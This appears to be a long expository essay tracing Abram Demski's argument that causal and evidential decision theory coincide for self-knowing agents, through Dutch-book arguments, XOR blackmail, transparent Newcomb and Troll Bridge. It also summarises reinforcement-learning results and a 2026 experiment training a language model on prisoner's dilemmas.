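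The jump at 0.5 causes the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, and noted that one may not exist otherwise. They think continuity is realistic, since even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code. For example, an opponent who runs the agent once and copies the result guesses heads with the same probability as the agent, so 0.5 is consistent.

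Halpern shows that a ratifiable act exists under two conditions. Randomizing must not itself lower the agent's utility, and learning that the agent randomizes must give no evidence beyond the corresponding mixture of what the pure acts would give. The second condition matters in Halpern's example, where a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to take, but always fills the red box if it expects the agent to randomize. An agent that randomizes would prefer to take red for certain, but if the predictor expects that, it puts the money in blue. Demski's exploration floor happens to hide this problem because it makes every strategy random. The predictor then always fills the red box, and the agent takes red as often as the floor allows. The floor does not help against the opponent with the cutoff at 0.5.

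For the version with selection functions, Demski uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Given the strategy the agent believes it has, the selection function returns the strategy it would then choose. If the whole map from believed strategy to chosen strategy is continuous, Brouwer's theorem implies that some strategy maps to itself.

A continuous selection function alone doesn't make the loop continuous. Against the cutoff opponent, an agent that knows its strategy exactly has beliefs that flip at 0.5. The beliefs change gradually if the agent is slightly uncertain of its strategy and spreads its estimate over a small interval around the true value. As that interval crosses 0.5, the agent's forecast of the opponent's guess shifts smoothly, and somewhere near there the agent is close to indifferent. But its forecast is then wrong, because the opponent responds to the true value and guesses the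 same side every time. Demski also concedes that Brouwer's theorem doesn't put the CDT and EDT equilibria near each other. The most one can do is construct selection functions for both theories that come close to any given strategy from Theorem 1.

Taylor proved that a suitable oracle exists for any finite collection of programs that consult it, and Demski took this as the answer to the existence worry. But when a probability exactly equals the number in the question, the oracle may reply at random, so an opponent that relies on it cannot have a sharp cutoff at 0.5. The proof shows that this kind of self-knowledge is coherent if no one in the world knows more than the oracle. It doesn't show that every Bayes net has a consistent strategy.

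### Do agents learn to be ratifiable?

Demski thinks the self-knowledge in the theorem is easier to acquire than it sounds, because logical inductors seem to develop it without being designed to. The best evidence about learning comes from Bell and colleagues, though the reinforcement learners they studied have no self-knowledge. These learners keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner explores enough, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges, then every action it still takes is a best action given that policy, so the policy is ratifiable.

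In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p expects 10p from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. It can therefore settle only on always taking both boxes, which earns 5, even though always taking one would earn 10. This happens because the learner compares the two actions while its policy is nearly constant, so the predictor behaves the same way in both samples. The comparison has the same effect as knowing D, but it doesn't require introspection.

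They also found that learners may never settle. In Death in Damascus, a learner that mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise explores at random never reaches the even split that ratifiability requires, so its policy can't converge. Smoother learners, which choose nearly equal actions with nearly equal probability, can fail too. Bell and colleagues built a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, and any learner that comes close to that mix moves away from it again. These results give some support to the claim that agents who settle do so on a ratifiable policy, but much less to the claim that agents will settle. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats these results as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies instead of learning the values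 of actions.

An experiment from 2026 also suggests this. Researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The researchers scored each answer against others from the same group and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Whenever a group contained both cooperators and defectors, the defectors beat the average. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory.

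The researchers note, as Demski does, that EDT would also defect if the model knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate. With these payoffs, EDT defects even if the model knows much less. Suppose the model considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, its copy cooperates with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 1/3. If it defects, its copy cooperates with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 2/3, so EDT recommends defection. The training, however, doesn't rely on the model knowing anything about this probability, since it compares answers drawn from a single policy.

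### Betting against the disagreement

Demski later tried to derive the same equality without assuming that the agent knows its strategy. *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) argues that an agent whose causal and evidential expectations differ will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Demski made the argument more rigorous in 2020. "CDT" here covers any theory that rates actions by counterfactuals, whether or not those counterfactuals are about physical causes.

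Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to action a, which CDT values at 10 and EDT at 4. Before the agent decides, a bookie offers a bet that pays 10 − U if the agent does a, and nothing otherwise. At this point even a follower of CDT treats its coming action like any other uncertain event, so it expects U to be 4 if it does a. The bet is therefore worth 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6 to the agent, and it will pay 0.4 for it.

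While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 0.2. The agent now evaluates its options causally. If it does a, it expects U to be 10, so the bet is worth nothing. If it does anything else, the bet is void. Selling therefore looks better whatever the agent does, so it sells and ends up 0.2 poorer. If EDT's value were higher, the bookie would offer the opposite bet.

The bets have to be small enough not to change what the agent does, and the bookie needs no knowledge that the agent lacks. But the probability of a must be positive, and the possible loss shrinks with it. At a probability of 0.001, the same bet would be worth only 0.006. Demski concludes that a theory of counterfactuals should agree with the conditional expectations, which is a weaker claim than that EDT is right. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct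 a sure loss for a CDT buyer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each and has put $3 in any box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75 per cent accurate. A CDT buyer will pay $0.20 the day before to avoid the offer.

A LessWrong commenter, apparently Alex Mennen, asked where the positive probability of a comes from. Suppose it comes from forced exploration. The agent chooses to do b, its favourite action, and sell the bet, but 10 per cent of the time the exploration rule makes it do a and keep the bet instead. It loses 0.2 when it does b and gains an average of 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 when it does a, so it makes an average of 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.38 per round. There is no Dutch book, because the agent sells the bet only when the bet is worthless.

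Demski replied that the betting argument still applies to CDT, even though this agent escapes it. Philosophers use CDT to advise agents of every kind, including those that explore, and its advice about a is still to sell the bet. This reply seems fair against causal decision theorists who defend their theory with the smoking lesion, since they too judge theories by the advice they give to agents who don't follow them. It is weaker against someone who judges a theory by what its followers do, since they make money in the commenter's example.

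Demski also accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who is certain to take both boxes can agree with EDT about the value of two-boxing but still disagree about the value of one-boxing, because no one can sell them a bet on an action they are sure they won't take. Demski replies that real agents are seldom that sure, even when their decision procedure is deterministic, because they can't work out its result before running it.

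## Perfect predictors, copies and XOR blackmail

In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski wanted the theorem to support the much broader claim that there is basically only one notion of counterfactual available, meaning one way to answer "what would happen if I did this?" CDT and EDT both lead to it if the agent knows itself well enough. An agent that uses it does badly on the famous problems, since it takes both boxes when Newcomb's predictor is imperfect and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski thought these problems called for other tools instead of a cleverer kind of counterfactual. Such tools include bargaining and updateless reasoning, which means choosing the policy that looks best before an observation instead of the act that looks best after it.

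Demski (2017) explains in *XOR Blackmail & Causality* that counterfactuals have so many free parameters that they can justify almost any answer someone already finds intuitive. Part of the theorem's appeal was that replacing counterfactuals with conditional expectations, if possible, would remove this freedom. Demski also doubted that advanced AI systems would face any fundamental barrier to introspection, so the theorem ought to apply to them.

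The broad claim holds only if the theorem covers the problems people care about, and the implementability assumption makes that doubtful. In 2018, Demski called it the shakiest of the assumptions, because it is easy to write down a problem in which something besides D influences the action.

### Predictors who foresee the draw

Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees the outcome of the agent's lottery, perhaps because it knows the seed of the agent's random number generator. The seed is then a parent of both the action and the prediction, so the two are still correlated given D.

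Suppose an agent knows it will take one box with probability 0.01. The predictor foresees the lottery's result, so the million is there if the agent takes one box and absent if it takes both. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. Intervening on the action does not change the seed, so for CDT the million is there with probability 0.01 whichever action the agent takes. CDT values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Changing the known probability would shift both of CDT's values equally, leaving the $1,000 gap, and would not affect EDT's values. With an exploration floor of 0.01, EDT's only consistent strategy is to take one box 99 per cent of the time, and CDT's is to take both boxes 99 per cent of the time.

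The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for an EDT agent to one-box. If the predictor matches the draw with probability r, whichever way the draw comes out, the agent values one-boxing at 1,000,000r and two-boxing at 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so it prefers one-boxing when r is above 0.5005. Demski later pointed out that the choice depends on whether the predictor knows something about the action that the agent doesn't. An EDT agent with enough self-knowledge takes both boxes against a predictor who knows no more about its action than it does, however good that predictor's record is.

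Death in Damascus changes in the same way. Harper's even split depended on Death not foreseeing the draw. If Death does foresee it, and the journey to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 1, then under EDT staying is worth −100 and fleeing −101, so he stays as often as the floor allows. Under CDT, if q is the known probability of fleeing, then fleeing is worth −100q − 1 and staying −100(1 − q). CDT's only consistent strategy is q = 0.495, where the two are equal. The man then expects −50.5 from either city, even though Death is always in the city he chooses.

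### Turning the prediction into an effect

Before writing the theorem, Demski had proposed a rule for such cases called the Law of Logical Causality. It applies when an agent satisfies ratifiability and conditioning on some event changes the probability the agent assigns to its own action. The agent must then treat the event as an effect of the action. A gene that influences smoking through the agent's strategy can still count as a cause, because an agent that knows its strategy learns nothing more about its action from the gene. But if a predictor foresees the draw from that strategy, the agent must treat the prediction as an effect of its action.

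If we redraw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the action to the prediction, CDT assigns an expected value of $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking both. Implementability holds again and the theories agree, this time because CDT's answer has changed to match EDT's. In Death in Damascus, CDT now treats Death as following the man wherever he goes, so it recommends that he stay where he is and avoid the journey.

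The main argument for the law is about how agents learn what their actions cause. An agent can vary its actions at random and see what else changes. If Death turns up wherever the man's coin sends him, every trial looks as if the journey brought Death there. An agent that learns only from its own experiments therefore can't distinguish a hidden parent of its action from an effect of it. Demski thought it somewhat unfair to judge decision theories by problems that make such experiments misleading.

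Demski developed this idea in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), proposing that no one should be able to correct a learning agent's counterfactuals systematically. Such an agent might play matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move before playing. The agent always gets 0, but its counterfactuals always imply that the other move would have earned 1. Since it can't foresee its own move, it expects 1/2 from each option, however long it plays. It would even turn down a sure 1/4 to keep playing. An agent that used its conditional expectations instead would know that both moves earn nothing.

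This is a good argument against trusting CDT's forecast in that game. It is less convincing as an argument about causes, because agents have other evidence about them. Someone who watched the predictor seal the box yesterday has a reason to think the prediction came before the choice, even if no experiment of theirs could confirm it. Schwarz agrees with the philosopher Arif Ahmed that there is no good reason to require an agent's acts to be evidentially independent of the past. If you are unsure whether you will take one box, learning that a reliable predictor expected you to would make it likely that you will. But it would give you no incentive to take one box, and nobody would normally infer that you control the prediction.

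The law also has an odd consequence for the smoking lesion problem if the lesion acts like a trembling hand, pushing people towards cigarettes after they have decided. Demski suggested that the lesion might then count as downstream of the action. But the lesion exists before the person acts, so calling it an effect of smoking seems like an ad hoc way to keep CDT and EDT equal.

### Correlated slips and distant copies

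In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey credits the philosopher Bas van Fraassen with a similar difficulty that doesn't involve a predictor. People sometimes fail to carry out what they have decided, and one person's failures can be correlated with another's.

The two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one each if neither does. If only one confesses, he serves none and the other serves eight. Suppose each has decided to confess but has a 1 per cent chance of losing his nerve and staying silent, they always lose their nerve together, and both know all this. EDT recommends silence because the expected sentence is one year for silence and five for confession. CDT holds the partner's chance of confessing fixed at 99 per cent, which gives 7.93 years for silence and 4.95 for confession, so it recommends confession. The theories therefore disagree even though each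 prisoner knows exactly how likely he is to confess. Even if the correlation is imperfect, EDT recommends silence when the chance that one prisoner loses his nerve, given that the other does, is above about 43 per cent.

Under Demski's law, each prisoner would treat his partner's slip as an effect of his own. That restores the agreement, but such a causal link is hard to believe in if the slips have an ordinary common cause, such as a drug in the prisoners' coffee.

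One could instead question whether slips are good evidence about deliberate acts. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, made this point about forced exploration. If an agent defects only because its exploration rule made it, others may forgive it and keep cooperating. The agent's expectation given defection is then well defined but misleading, because it is based on accidental defections. Demski agreed, but still thought exploration might reveal something about counterfactuals. For the prisoners, this suggests distinguishing deciding to stay silent from staying silent by accident. But then the agent would be comparing decisions, and Theorem 1 is about an agent that compares actions.

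A reader of Demski's 2018 defence offered a different counterexample. Two copies of a deterministic agent, far apart but with the same information, each choose an action. A rational agent that is uncertain what the copies will do will still be certain that they will do the same thing. Under the law, each action would have to be an effect of the other, and a Bayes net can't contain such a loop.

Demski replied that the CDT in question uses logical causation, not physical causation. On this view, an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy, because both run the same computation. The loop disappears if A stands for the output of that computation and both copies' movements are effects of it. But a traditional causal decision theorist has no reason to accept that diagram, since neither copy can physically affect the other. The reply therefore preserves the equality for a version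 of CDT that already includes much of what evidentialists wanted.

### XOR blackmail

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that termites have got into the agent's house, a disaster (T) that would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether T has happened and whether the agent would pay $1,000 if it received a letter asking for the money. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these is true (an XOR condition). The agent knows all this and receives the letter.

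If the agent pays, "would pay" is true, so T must be false. If it refuses, T must be true. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000. This holds even if the agent knows its strategy, because the predictor foresees which action the random draw will select.

A CDT agent calculates the probability of T given that the letter has arrived, and uses the same probability to evaluate both paying and refusing. Suppose the agent knows that it pays with probability 0.01. The letter could have come because T is true and the agent would refuse, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, or because T is false and the agent would pay, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. These are equally likely, so T has probability 1/2 given the letter. Refusing therefore has an expected value of −$500,000, and paying has an expected value of −$501,000.

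| Known chance of paying | Theory | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| 1% | CDT | −$501,000 | −$500,000 |
| 99% | EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| 99% | CDT | −$1,102 | −$102 |

Whatever the known probability is, EDT prefers paying and CDT prefers refusing by $1,000. With a floor of 0.01, EDT's only consistent strategy is to pay 99 per cent of the time, and CDT's is to pay 1 per cent of the time.

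Paying does not prevent termites. Before any letter arrives, both agents face an expected loss of $10,000 from T. The EDT agent also expects to pay the blackmailer $980.10, because it receives the letter and pays whenever T is false and its draw selects paying. The CDT agent expects to pay $9.90. Updateless reasoning therefore recommends refusing, as CDT does.

Implementability is the only assumption of the theorem that fails, because D is not the action's only parent. The agent still knows D, and the floor keeps both actions possible. Demski at first could not find a causal net for the problem, because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the action. The solution was to add a node A′ for what the agent does if it sees the letter. A′ and T determine whether the letter is sent. The agent's actual action copies A′ if the letter arrives, and otherwise the agent doesn't pay.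 Intervening on the action then leaves A′, the letter and T unchanged, but conditioning on the action changes their probabilities.

If the blackmailer knew only the agent's probabilities and drew independently from them, the two theories would agree. For the agent that pays 1 per cent of the time, T would have probability 1/2 whichever action it took, so both theories would recommend refusing.

Demski had expected to accept the law's consequences wherever implementability failed. In Newcomb's problem, that means accepting that an agent controls a prediction of its own choice. In XOR blackmail, it would mean accepting that paying the blackmailer controls whether the house has termites.

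### Demski changes course

After a discussion with someone named only as Benja, Demski added a note to the top of the original post, expressing much less optimism about its general direction and calling XOR blackmail a "counterexample-in-spirit". The theorem was unaffected, but the case suggested that there is an intuitive notion of causation that an EDT agent can't learn by experiment and that isn't just wishful thinking. Demski did not know where that notion came from or whether to trust it. *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, dated 15 November 2017, weeks after the theorem, sets out the problem at more length.

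By October 2018, Demski was defending the equality again, but with a large exception, because the learning argument only applies to actions that the agent keeps taking. An agent that never pays and receives the letter can be sure that T has happened, so CDT and EDT both correctly value refusing at −$1,000,000. They can still disagree about paying, which CDT values at −$1,001,000 and EDT values at −$1,000 in the limit as the probability of paying goes to zero. If the agent never pays, it gets no experience that could correct either value.

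Demski's intuition was now that XOR blackmail shouldn't count against the equality anyway. To predict the agent, the blackmailer has to show a simulated copy of it a letter that may never be sent in reality. An agent that sees the letter should therefore either choose its policy updatelessly or doubt that the letter is real. Newcomb's original problem is different because the predictor can simulate the agent without giving it false information. This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the thesis to the claim that CDT and EDT agree in a class of problems that excludes those requiring updateless reasoning.

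A different problem, transparent Newcomb, led Demski to give up this division in January 2019, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. In this problem, the agent can see into both boxes. In Demski's version, the small box holds $100 and the large one holds $1,000 when full. The predictor first runs a perfect simulation in which the agent sees both boxes full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also finds both boxes full. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty.

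An agent that sees two full boxes and believes what it sees must be certain that it will take only the large one, because the predictor would otherwise have left that box empty. Two-boxing then has probability zero, even if the agent has an exploration rule. If that rule tells the agent never to do what it is certain it will do, it takes both boxes, but Demski considered this a very strange reason to two-box. The natural conclusion is that an agent who would take both boxes would never see two full ones outside the predictor's simulation, but the agent can't learn this by conditioning or experimenting.

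The agent can instead admit that it might be in the simulation. Suppose it expects to take one box and thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated or the real agent. If it is real, taking both boxes earns $1,100. If it is simulated, taking both means the large box will be empty and the real agent will get only $100. Two-boxing is therefore worth $600 on average and one-boxing $1,000, so even a CDT agent takes one box.

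Demski concluded that the equality between CDT and EDT came partly from insisting on a certain kind of Bayes net. In the theorem's setting, an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, so it can't see a full box and still wonder whether the box is real. Jessica Taylor had studied a framework that allows this doubt, in which an agent without memory may be in any of several situations that look the same. In that framework, CDT can follow the policies that updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends if the agent gives more weight to possibilities that contain more copies of its situation. Caspar Oesterheld had found a similar result for EDT with a different rule for weighing them.

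The title's claim that CDT=EDT turned out to be too strong. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that UDT is best at coordinating an agent's choices across its possible situations, followed by EDT and then CDT, and Demski added a correction. In a later note at the top of the post, Demski no longer endorses its general direction but stands by most of its specific observations.

### Troll Bridge and the view from 2020

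Demski returned to the equality between CDT and EDT in his revised betting argument of 2020, but he no longer treated it as a reason to do without CDT. The main reason was a problem described in *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. A troll will blow up the bridge, for −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent follows EDT, but has a rule to keep its conditional expectations defined. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses. The troll counts this as the bad reason. The agent is also certain of anything it can prove, and it can prove the following:

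1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses.
2. Because of the proof, the agent values crossing at −10, which is worse than staying put. It can only have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, and doesn't cross. It would refuse even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. A version of the agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

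The agent's reasoning resembles that in the smoking lesion problem, since it treats crossing as a symptom of a fault in its own logic. Self-knowledge was supposed to protect EDT from mistakes like this, but here the agent makes the mistake by reasoning about itself.

CDT can avoid this argument. The second step of the proof assumes that the agent rates an action by its expectation given that action, so a proof that crossing is bad automatically lowers the rating of crossing. If the agent keeps its counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones, a proof need not lower the rating, and the argument fails. Demski noted that such an agent can cross the bridge and still have counterfactual expectations that match its conditional ones exactly. So two agents can satisfy the same equality and behave differently, depending on whether they use the conditional expectations directly or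 arrive at the same numbers in another way.

In 2020, Demski therefore held that CDT might still be the better theory, even if its expectations ought to match EDT's. Demski also conceded that this equality is almost the most boring possible answer to how counterfactuals work. It leaves most of the interesting problems to updateless reasoning or something more exotic.

The post dated this view to late 2019 and mentioned newer developments still to be worked out. MIRI (2021) quoted Demski as having felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some of the mathematics. Demski had delayed explaining this, partly to write up more formal results, but had spent most of the time on other research.
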